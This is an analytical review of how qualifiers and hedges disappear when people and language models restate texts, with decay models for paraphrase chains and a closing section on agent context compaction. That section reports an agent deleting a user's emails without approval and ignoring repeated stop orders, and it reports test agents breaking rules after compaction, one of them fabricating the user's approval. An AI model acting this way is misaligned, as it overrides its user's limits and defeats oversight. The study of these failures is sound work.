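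Belem and colleagues summarise *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), in which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues used question-answering tasks to compare models at different stages of training. A preference for phrases that strengthen certainty appeared only after training on human preferences. Both the reward models and the preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty.

Those models were answering questions, however, and a model that rewrites a text is supposed to report someone else's level of certainty. Newer models also differ too much for a simple version of this explanation to hold. When they changed the level of certainty while rewriting news, GPT-5.4 mostly lowered it and Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly raised it. Perhaps companies now reward different styles. A better test would give the same sentences to an open model before and after preference training, but Belem and colleagues did not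 run that test, and they treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

Peters and Bertazzoli report that when ChatGPT-5 chose a generic statement as the best way to report a finding, it explained that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message". One would expect this from a model trained to be decisive, but a chatbot's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused that choice.

### Remembering the gist

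People sometimes restate a text long after reading it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, people store the exact wording of a message separately from its gist and forget the wording sooner. Someone who read about the stroke drug last year might remember that it prevents strokes but not that the patients were over 60.

The theory predicts that writers will drop qualifiers more often as time passes, and less often when they have the source open. It still allows some qualifiers to be part of the gist rather than the wording. For example, a nurse whose patients all take blood thinners may see an exception for those drugs as the main point.

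The closest experimental evidence concerns quantities. In 2015, Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues asked people to memorise statements about invented animals, some about "many" of them and some generic. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, report that participants misremembered 63.5% of the "many" statements about generalizable traits as generics, and made the reverse error significantly less often. Distracting people with a second task did not significantly change the error rates, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show whether people lost the word "many" while learning the statement, between learning and the test, or during recall.

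A qualifier can disappear even when no one has forgotten it, though forgetting may explain some careless citations. Press officers can keep the paper open while they write, and the models in these experiments had the whole source in their input.

### The pull of generics

Generics are easy to use because they stay acceptable despite exceptions. Clelland and Haigh (2025) point out in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that a single counterexample falsifies a claim about all women but not a generic claim about women. So a writer who cuts "except in those who take blood thinners" may feel that "the drug lowers the risk of stroke" is still true.

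People also accept generics on little evidence, yet take them to apply to nearly every case. Peters and colleagues describe experiments by Cimpian and colleagues (2010) about invented animals called "lorches". When told that 30% of lorches had some feature, people tended to agree that "lorches have" it. But when they were first told that "lorches have" the feature, they expected more than 90% of lorches to have it. If a writer turns "30% of lorches" into "lorches" and a reader takes "lorches" to mean nearly all of them, the claim has tripled in scope, even though both used the word in the ordinary way.

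The effect may be weaker for real health news. Clelland and Haigh found that people read generic headlines as only slightly broader than headlines with "some".

Peters and colleagues argue that scientists have a "generalization bias", an automatic tendency to extend findings beyond the evidence without meaning to. Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose 100 people each differ in some way that might affect whether a claim applies to them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide them into those the claim covers and those it doesn't, which is more than 10³⁰. Considering only a few characteristics helps, but not for long. With k yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ᵏ groups of people and

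possible scopes = 2^(2ᵏ)

Three yes-or-no characteristics give 8 groups and 256 possible scopes for a claim. Five give 32 groups and more than four billion possible scopes. Nobody can check them all, so every general claim ignores some qualifiers that might matter.

This explains why authors can't state every possible limit, but it poorly explains why a summary drops a limit that the source states. A person summarizing the drug study doesn't need to search billions of possible scopes to find "adults over 60", because the phrase is on the page. Peters and colleagues distinguish unavoidable overgeneralizations from avoidable ones and call only the tendency to make avoidable ones a bias.

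They also point to scientists' own writing, citing a count in which 89% of the articles in the 2019 psychology study contained at least one generic about the results (DeJesus later gave the figure as 79%). Articles on small studies were no less likely to contain generics than articles on large ones, so authors were not reserving them for stronger evidence. Articles that described participants' racial backgrounds were less likely to contain generics, perhaps because their authors had thought more about whom they had studied. DeJesus and colleagues even found unintended generics in their own earlier papers.

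Other research cited by Peters and colleagues suggests that explaining a pattern makes people neglect exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked some people to explain why objects belonged to certain categories and others to think aloud. Those who gave explanations became better at classifying typical objects but worse at exceptional ones. Press officers and journalists spend much of their time explaining findings, so they may be prone to the same error, though the participants were not writing summaries.

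One objection is that scientists intend an unspoken "other things being equal", which their colleagues understand. Peters and colleagues reply that other scientists would then criticise such generalizations less often than they do. Peters and Bertazzoli tested this more directly. If experts silently add the missing limits, they should interpret a generic claim much as they do an explicitly limited one. But psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished generics from past-tense claims more sharply than laypeople did.

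Experts notice the difference when they read, yet many of them write generics. Peters and colleagues consider three explanations: that scientists don't know about the problem, that they knowingly overstate their findings, or that they have an unconscious bias. They favour the last because the other two seem unlikely. Their list leaves out ordinary habit. Generics fit the usual advice to write active, concise sentences, as DeJesus notes, and an author can follow that advice without misjudging how widely the result applies. The frequency of generics in journals therefore doesn't show what causes them.

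Peters and Bertazzoli also included two chatbots in their comparison. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points more generalizable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points higher than laypeople. The gaps were larger for credibility, at 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively. Peters and Bertazzoli suggest that these higher ratings may explain why models use so many generics in summaries.

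Their own data make that doubtful. DeepSeek rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 did, but it chose a generic as the best way to report a finding only 4% of the time, far less often than ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 rated generics as more credible than DeepSeek did, but two chatbots are too few to show that a model's ratings predict how it writes.

### What a model already accepts

Belem and colleagues found little evidence that models make claims stronger when they agree with what the models learned in training and weaker when they don't. They asked models about each research claim the models had rewritten and combined the answers into a score for how strongly each model supported or opposed the claim. They then compared these scores with how much certainty had risen or fallen in the rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction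 from what this explanation predicts.

Zahraei and colleagues found that models add doubt to claims they firmly reject, but ordinary research findings may include few such claims. A model's belief in a routine finding therefore probably doesn't explain why it removes "may" from that finding.

Models may also replace a paper's cautious sentence with a firmer, more familiar one, because they may have seen many general scientific claims during training. They can't do this as easily with a particular patient's X-ray. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the lower rates in X-ray reports, but they did not test it, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the radiologists' conventions.

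### Why lost qualifiers rarely return

An editor who checks only whether a summary makes sense will notice a missing claim but not a missing qualifier. Cutting the qualifiers from "The drug lowers the risk of stroke in adults over 60, except in those who take blood thinners" leaves "The drug lowers the risk of stroke", which is still a complete sentence. Cutting the main claim instead would leave only a fragment, which the editor would catch. The archive instruction can lose its qualifiers unnoticed in the same way, especially if an agent keeps only what its next step needs.

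Once a summary drops a qualifier, later writers in a strict chain can only guess at it or draw on outside knowledge, because the shortened version does not show whether an age limit was 60 or 40, or even that there was an exception.

This argument is much stronger for exceptions and scope limits than for hedges. Anyone can add "may" to a sentence without knowing whether the original had it, and cautious writers often do. So one would expect lost exceptions to stay lost in a strict chain, while certainty could rise or fall.

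When Belem and colleagues had two models repeatedly rewrite sentences about X-rays, versions that had become more certain than the original rarely changed back. Versions that had become less certain were more likely to switch to being more certain than the original. The models' rewrites of research findings did not show this asymmetry.

Models also weaken claims, which neither deletion nor the difficulty of recovering lost words can explain. In one example from Belem and colleagues, a paper said its results "suggest the value" of testing cancer treatments on tumours grown in chicken eggs. GPT-5.4 nano added a "may", writing that the method "may provide a valuable platform". The same paper described the "remarkable" efficacy of a drug delivery method, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote only that it "shows promise".

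Human writers also add qualifiers. Reporters sometimes include caveats that a press release lacked, and later papers added uncertainty to the irrigation statistics almost as often as they removed it. Outside knowledge explains some of these additions, and genre may explain others. "Shows promise" is a stock phrase in medical news, and a writer who uses it will weaken a bold claim but strengthen a very tentative one.

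### How strong the evidence is for each cause

The evidence is strongest for genre, at least in language models, because Belem and colleagues changed the requested style while keeping the source sentences the same. Shortening, which comes second, is clearly associated with greater certainty, but much of the increase in certainty remains when length hardly changes.

The tendency to turn quantified claims into generic ones ranks third among the causes. Experiments show this tendency, but most of them used invented animals and did not ask people to write summaries. Incentives rank lower because the measured rewards for bold wording are small, though incentives probably mattered in some political documents. Forgetting the exact wording is a plausible cause when people restate something they read long ago, but the recall experiments can't separate it from the tendency toward generics.

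Preference training ranks sixth because the evidence for it comes from models answering questions, not rewriting text. Prior belief ranks last as a general explanation because it failed the one direct test on ordinary findings, but it may well be the main reason models weaken claims they have learned are false.

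## What repetition adds to a single restatement

A writer who drops one qualifier in ten produces a fairly accurate summary, but ten such writers, each summarizing the last one's summary, may end with a very poor one if losses continue at the same rate and nobody restores the lost qualifiers.

### Steady loss

Suppose each restatement drops a given qualifier with probability q, and nothing restores it. The qualifier must then survive every step to reach the end of the chain:

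share surviving n steps = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each step drops 10% of the remaining qualifiers, 59% survive five steps and 35% survive ten. If each step drops 20%, 33% survive five steps and 11% survive ten.

The more qualifiers a text has, the less likely they are to all survive repeated summarization. The archive instruction has three ("in the archive folder", "except the audit records" and "until I confirm"). If each has a 10% chance of being dropped at each step, independently of the others, all three survive five steps only 21% of the time. The chance is higher if qualifiers tend to be lost together, for example because a careless writer drops all three at once.

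### Loss with restoration

Let r be the probability that a restatement restores a missing qualifier. If a share L of the qualifiers is missing before a step, then

share missing after the step = L(1 − r) + (1 − L)q

The first term counts qualifiers that stay missing, and the second counts new losses. The total stops changing when restorations balance losses, so that Lr = (1 − L)q. Solving for L gives

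level at which loss settles = q ÷ (q + r)

If each summary has a 20% chance of dropping a qualifier that is present (q) and a 30% chance of restoring one that is missing (r), the share of qualifiers missing settles at 40% over repeated summaries. If r is only 5%, it settles at 80%. When each summary is written only from the previous one, r should be close to zero for exceptions but can be much higher for hedges such as "may".

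### Fragile and robust qualifiers

Loss can also level off without any restoration if some qualifiers are easier to lose than others. Suppose a share f of them is fragile and disappears with probability a at each step, while the rest are robust and always survive:

share missing after n steps = f × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]

The share of qualifiers missing rises towards f, the fraction that are fragile, and levels off there. Later restatements drop fewer qualifiers than earlier ones only because most of the fragile ones have already gone.

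### Five paraphrases in a row

In the five-step paraphrase chains of Belem and colleagues, most of the change in certainty for research findings came with the first paraphrase. The share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose sharply at that step and then stayed about level, as did the share that sounded less certain.

By contrast, the share of X-ray sentences that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth paraphrases. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it doubled from 20% to 40%. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3. Belem and colleagues suggest that X-ray sentences have more to weaken because they have a higher density of hedges.

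If Claude had strengthened a constant 20% of the sentences it had not yet strengthened at each step, with no reversals, 67% would have sounded more certain after five steps. The table compares that prediction with three others that match the observed 20% and 40%. All other figures are calculated.

| Paraphrases | Steady 20% loss | Loss with restoration | Fragile and fully robust | Fragile and nearly robust |
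|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 36% | 36% | 33% |
| 4 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 37% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 42% | 42% | 54% |

The restoration column assumes that 28% of the strengthened sentences return to their original certainty at each step. The next column assumes no returns, but makes 42% of the sentences fragile, with a 48% chance of strengthening at each step. These two columns match exactly, and they would continue to match however long the chain became. Starting with nothing missing, the restoration rule gives

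share missing after n steps = [q ÷ (q + r)] × [1 − (1 − q − r)ⁿ]

which is the formula for fragile and robust qualifiers with f = q ÷ (q + r) and a = q + r. Totals for each step therefore can't show which explanation is right.

The last column assumes that 22.5% of the sentences have a 72% chance of strengthening at each step and the rest have a 5% chance. It may be the most realistic of the three, because Belem and colleagues found that the share was still rising at the fifth paraphrase, where the two matching columns are almost flat. It predicts 54% after ten paraphrases instead of 42%, so five steps are a poor basis for predicting a longer chain.

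### Following individual sentences

Data on individual sentences could distinguish between the explanations. If restoration occurs, 28% of the sentences that sound more certain than the original at one step should no longer do so at the next, whereas none should change back if every sentence is simply fragile or robust.

Belem and colleagues tracked each sentence for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano. X-ray sentences that had become more certain rarely changed back, which is hard to reconcile with a return rate of more than a quarter at every step. So the difference between fragile and robust sentences probably explains more of the slowdown than restoration does.

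Restoration also fits the findings poorly. On average, the models made about 27% of the sentences more certain in the first paraphrase. For restoration to produce a plateau straight after that, the strengthening rate q and the restoration rate r must add up to nearly 100%, so almost three quarters of the strengthened sentences would have to change back at each step. In the charts, most sentences instead settle into one state or drift in one direction.

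Half of the X-ray sample was deliberately made up of sentences that express certainty, such as "The right lung is clear", and so have no hedge to lose. But the fragile sentences can't simply be the doubtful ones. Models raised the certainty of only 25% to 30% of the most tentative quarter of the X-ray sentences after one rewrite, well below the 48% that the simplest version requires. This is only a rough check, because the range covers several models and includes simplification.

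Alternatively, the chance of loss may fall for every sentence after the first step, because the first paraphrase starts from a human's sentence while later ones start from the model's own prose, which may already have the wording the model prefers. This would also produce a plateau without reversals. Researchers could test this by having a model paraphrase each original sentence 50 times, starting from the original each time. If the sentences differ in fragility as the table assumes, the model should strengthen some in roughly half to three quarters of the attempts and the others rarely or never.

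### Why more certainty is not the same as a lost hedge

These calculations use a rise in certainty as a proxy for a lost qualifier, but either can occur without the other. In one of the X-ray chains, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The hedge disappeared only in the last step, though a reader might have found "may" slightly stronger than "could". A paraphrase can also sound more certain because the model used a stronger verb, even if it kept every hedge. The measure can miss lost scope limits and exceptions.

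Part of the apparent slowdown in loss may also come from errors by the model that judged certainty. If it wrongly rated 9% of the unchanged X-ray sentences as more certain at every step, as it did with rewrites of research findings that were supposed to be equally certain, the true share of sentences that became more certain would be about 12% after one paraphrase and 34% after five. A steady 12% loss per step would reach 47% after five, so the gap between prediction and result would be 13 points instead of 27.

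### Longer chains of model rewrites

Other studies have run much longer chains but did not track hedges. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate texts from English into another language and back, 100 times. A separate model then measured the share of facts in each version that agreed with the original.

In one translation chain through Thai, the original news item described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car "worth £50,000". The second version added a qualifier, changing the value to "up to £50,000". By the tenth version, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

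Facts survived far better in chains through French than in chains through Thai. When each round went through several languages and alternated between models, the factual score fell below 0.08 out of 1 by the tenth round and ended at 0.04. Those chains also levelled off, but only after losing nearly all their factual content, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the facts survived.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested 30 news articles in chains where models rephrased the English text without translating it. Factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Certainty in the research findings, by contrast, plateaued early, so a text may stop sounding more certain while its facts continue to change.

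Low temperature made the translation chains more stable. Near temperature 0, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds through French and then held, whereas at temperature 1 it kept falling. Belem and colleagues, however, found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion in single rewrites. These results are compatible. Output at temperature 0 hardly varies, so a chain can reach a text that the model keeps reproducing, even if that text has already lost a "may".

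*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes 15 rounds of paraphrasing that settled into a small set of recurring wordings, even with different prompts or models. A hedge could therefore disappear in one version and return in the next because the model is alternating between two phrasings. In data on individual sentences, the hedge would appear to have been restored, although the model would have recovered nothing from the original.

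Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and the researchers tracked its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. In most cases, the texts from later steps differed measurably from those produced at the first step, though less often when the task was to rephrase.

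To find where each property was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts its final value from its initial one. If the line has intercept I and slope s, and s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to

settling point = I ÷ (1 − s)

The restoration rule has the same form, with intercept q and slope 1 − q − r, so the settling point is again q ÷ (q + r). However, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to a whole 50-step chain instead of a single step. They found a settling point for every combination of model, task and property, but they didn't measure hedging, so their results don't show where certainty would settle.

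A model's first output can be a poor guide to its later ones. In one study, when models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine. Similarly, the model that keeps the most qualifiers in a single summary might not keep the most after repeated summarization.

### Asking for accuracy at every step

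Instructions can slow the drift. In the translation chains, telling the model not to "add, omit, or modify any details" preserved more facts than a bare request to translate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) removed the instruction to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" from an experiment with 15 agents, and the message moved away from its original meaning faster.

In another version, the researchers told the agents to be "as inaccurate as possible", and the drift did not differ detectably from the version with no instruction. This surprising result may reflect the measure more than the agents, because the researchers scored overall similarity in meaning, which may hardly change when a message loses "may" or "unless". The result therefore doesn't conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy often produced broader conclusions.

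Belem and colleagues tested their instruction to preserve certainty only on single rewrites, so its effect over a chain is unknown. The effect would depend on whether all qualifiers are equally likely to be lost. If each step loses 20% of the remaining qualifiers and the instruction halves that to 10%, total loss after five steps falls from 67% to 41%. But if only 42% of qualifiers are fragile and the instruction halves their chance of loss at each step from 48% to 24%, total loss falls only from 40% to 31% after five steps and from 42% to 39% after ten, because the instruction mostly delays the losses. A lasting improvement would require the instruction to make some of the fragile qualifiers robust.

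### Chains of people

No published experiment appears to have tracked individual hedges through a chain of human writers, though two human experiments come close. Belem and colleagues note that studies of science communication have not isolated the effect of repeated rewriting with the same task at each step.

Dubois, Rucker and Tormala (2011), in *From Rumors to Facts, and Facts to Rumors*, studied how sure people were of what they passed on. *The corporate game of ‘telephone’* (Kellogg School of Management, 2011) describes one experiment in which participants passed a rumour along a chain that a restaurant used worm meat in its burgers. The first participants learned that the source was very unsure of the rumour, but this doubt disappeared as it was passed on, and later participants were much less willing to eat there. In another experiment, a hotel recommendation stayed positive but lost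 its certainty, which made people less likely to book.

Both doubt and confidence therefore faded, whereas repeated paraphrasing of X-ray sentences mainly increased certainty. Dubois and colleagues argue that people pay more attention to a belief than to how sure they are of it, and found that drawing attention to certainty helped people pass it on. They studied certainty as a property of beliefs, so their results don't show how often words such as "may" are lost.

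Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the effect of repetition from that of shortening. Online workers condensed each of 16 medical abstracts from about 2,000 characters to 64 in five steps, with each worker seeing only the previous summary. Other workers summarized the original abstracts directly to the length reached at each step. Any difference between summaries of equal length should therefore come from repetition.

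The chains preserved fewer facts in full, and the gap was especially large for the study's conclusion, at more than 15 percentage points. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but a lower one after researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This qualification became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the final summary in one chain contradicted the paper.

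Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that repeated summaries based on the best version from the previous step preserved most kinds of fact about as well as direct summaries did. A clear intermediate text may be easier to summarize than a dense abstract. Summaries based on the worst version preserved facts less well, since one careless worker could damage everything that followed.

The experiment also measured the chance that information already in a summary would survive the next step. That chance rose along the chain for key words and numbers, as one would expect if the most easily lost ones disappeared first, but it fell for complete facts. A summary can keep the numbers "50" and "71" without making clear that they were the participants' ages. Each step also halved the space available. The facts included scope limits such as age and sex, but the researchers did not track hedges.

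## Constraints lost when an agent's history is summarized

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can manage a user's inbox and calendar, to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting messages without her approval. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

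A screenshot shows Yue ordering the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing deletion commands. She finally ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, the researcher Kate Crawford later told a technology conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". That retelling also left out some limits, since one command in the screenshot covered only messages older than 15 February that were not on a list of emails to keep.

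The lost instruction can explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored the orders to stop, which Yue sent after the compaction. Yue had not fully explained the agent's behavior herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) accordingly presents compaction as Yue's explanation, and it describes only an attempt to delete her emails.

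### How compaction works

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, an agent's software sends the model a system message, which contains standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, followed by the history of the session. The history includes the user's requests, the model's replies and everything the tools returned. An agent that reads 400 emails therefore adds the text of all 400 to its history.

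Compaction usually goes like this:

1. After each step, the software compares the length of the history with a threshold. Many programs set it at 90% to 95% of the context window, though some compact after as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.
2. Once the history passes the threshold, the software asks a model for a summary that will let the work continue. This is usually the same model that is doing the task, but it can be a cheaper one.
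3. The software discards the history and gives the agent the system message, the summary and an instruction to carry on. Some programs also keep the latest messages word for word.
4. The history grows again, and the next compaction starts from a text that begins with the previous summary.

The software reinserts the original system message after each summary, but a rule that the user typed once into the conversation survives only if the summary repeats it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this difference by giving three models the same rules through different channels. Summarization did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, but it increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from the agent's memory and 33 when a tool had returned it.

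Storing a rule in memory helps only if the software loads it again after compaction. OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but Yue, the director, had given her rule in the chat. After the incident, the agent promised to make the rule permanent.

The summaries are also very short. When Wang and colleagues compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of nearly the same length, so in a long session an instruction shares about the same space with far more material.

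### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool worked without separate approval. Whenever the agent paused, a script prompted it to keep going but never approved a deletion. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it using OpenClaw's template, and the agent continued from the summary.

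The agent deleted no email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them. It deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the constraint, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary dropped it.

Wang and colleagues ran the agent 20 times up to the point of compaction, then continued each run five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep working." The 100 sessions therefore share 20 summaries and are not independent tests. There were no deletions before compaction, but 20 runs could easily miss a deletion rate of 5%. The difference after compaction is still too large to blame on chance alone.

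OpenClaw's template has a heading for constraints and preferences, but three quarters of the summaries omitted this constraint. Repeating it right after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. In one session, the summary had also changed the goal from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam, and restoring a constraint doesn't necessarily undo such a change.

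### Planted constraints

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints beginning "For the rest of this session", such as using metric units, keeping the user's phone number out of files, and drafting emails without sending them. They added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories of three kinds: sessions in which an agent used tools, long online research, and chats made by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. Models then summarized the histories using either a general prompt from Anthropic, which asks for the state of the work and next steps, or OpenClaw's template.

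| Summarizer and request | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, general | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, general | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, template | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, general | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, template | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The percentages show how often the constraint was still in the summary. Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17%, but this includes two methods that don't write summaries and lost almost every constraint. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small model rates as unimportant. Without them, average retention is 23% overall, about 9% for the open models and 50% for GPT-5.4 mini, even though GPT-5.4 mini summarized histories more than twice as long.

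The chat results may understate retention in ordinary use. A summarizer could assume that an instruction from the first of 128 unrelated conversations no longer applies, despite the words "for the rest of this session". But retention was also low in the research histories, most of which were single unbroken sessions.

Retention depended on both length and position. In the tool-use sessions, it reached about 90% on short histories of 10,000 tokens. The next table shows results for gpt-oss-120b with the template on longer histories.

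| Where the constraint was | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle of the session | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

The request for a summary comes at the end of the history, so halving the history brings an early constraint much closer to the request but hardly moves one in the last message. This fits the large improvement in the first row and the almost unchanged figure in the last row. Users normally state their rules at the outset, which is where these summarizers are most likely to lose them.

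Stronger wording helped a little. With the general request, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded constraints in the tool-use sessions. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 19%, adding "This is an important constraint" to 22%, and using both to 24%. Repeating a constraint throughout the chat histories also helped, mostly over the first ten mentions.

Changing the summarizer's instructions had a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues told it to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. Naming the property helped, as it did with the instruction to preserve certainty in rewrites, but most of the constraints were still lost.

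### Company rules and safety norms

Chen tested what agents do when a request conflicts with an earlier rule. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then received a series of harmless tasks, followed by a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Chen checked the resulting tool call automatically, for example from the domain of the recipient's address.

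Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in its full history. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions, and when they had never received a rule they did the forbidden thing in 47%. Converted to compliance rates, with the full-history rate as the upper limit, these figures give an effective retention of

(70 − 53) ÷ (100 − 53) = 36%

Compaction thus removed nearly two thirds of the rules' effect on behaviour. Violation rates after compaction varied greatly by model, from zero for GLM-5.1 and 4% of sessions for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5.

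DeepSeek broke rules in 59% of sessions after compaction, compared with 37% of sessions in which it had received no rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task seem normal while leaving out the rule against it. Each group had only 27 sessions, though, so chance could explain the difference.

Five of the nine rules were company policies that forbade otherwise ordinary actions, such as writing emails in a language other than English or spending more than $100. Violations of these policies rose from 0% to 50%. The other four were general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of them rose by only six percentage points.

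Models often refuse obviously dangerous requests without being told to, so an agent may still comply with a safety norm that its summary has dropped. Higher compliance with safety norms therefore does not show that summaries kept them more often. Models have no similar tendency to observe a company's spending limit without being told about it. An organization that checks its agents only with obviously dangerous requests could conclude that compaction is harmless while summaries are dropping its own policies.

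Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Allowing 300 words instead of 15 raised the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88% and lowered violations from 28% to 7%, so the 30% figure can't be assumed to hold for every product. But in small sets of sessions using summary components from LangGraph and LangMem, which developers use to build real agents, Chen found violations in 65% to 95% of sessions.

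### Rules lost over successive summaries

Long jobs can involve dozens of compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked three rules through coding tasks that take agents hours. The agent had to recreate a command-line program that it could run but not read. The rules, given in the first message, were to write its own implementation, not to copy the original, and not to use the internet. At each compaction, the software prompted for a summary that included "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

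The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, or 31%. The table compares later summaries with what would happen if each one dropped 31% of the rules that remained and restored none.

| Summary | Rules missing, observed | Rules missing, constant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

Losses accumulated, but much more slowly than the constant rate predicts. After the first summary, a loss of only about 7% per step would produce the level at the tenth. In the paraphrase chains, change slowed similarly after a large first step.

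However, part of the curve comes from mixing different models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models also averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, compared with five for Claude. The later positions in the table therefore contain mostly GPT runs, which would raise the average number of omitted rules even if no model's summaries got worse over time.

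That probably doesn't account for the whole rise. If every model had dropped rules at its overall average rate from the start, Claude would have needed to write at least two thirds of the first summaries to bring their average down to 0.92, which is unlikely because the three models worked on the same tasks at the same thresholds. The models probably did lose more rules as they went on. Violations also rose in Chen's much shorter chains, from 0% to 78% over four compactions. But the pooled figures don't reliably show how fast any one model's losses grew.

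### Real coding sessions

The same study examined 44 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% when a second model judged more strictly.

Summaries lost some kinds of constraint far more often than others. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

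All three constraints in the archive instruction from the start are of the two vulnerable kinds. "Until I confirm" is a process instruction, while "in the archive folder" and "except the audit records" limit what the agent may act on. At these rates, all three would survive one compaction about a quarter of the time if the losses were independent.

### Why retention was 17% in one study and 81% in another

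The choice of model alone could produce a gap this large. In the tasks with three rules, every model got the same request for a summary, and the average summary contained 83% of the rules for Claude Opus 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of the summarizers in the 17% result were fairly small open models, whereas the real sessions came from Claude Code.

The two studies also counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, many of which Wang and colleagues would exclude as part of the goal. For process instructions and scope exclusions alone, retention in the real sessions was about 64%. Wang and colleagues told their judge to be strict about whether the constraint was present as an instruction, while the judge of the real sessions also accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied.

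Position is another likely reason. The 17% comes from constraints in the first message, the worst position for retention, whereas users in real sessions can add instructions at any point. The study of real sessions didn't report retention by position or length, so the size of this effect in those sessions is unknown.

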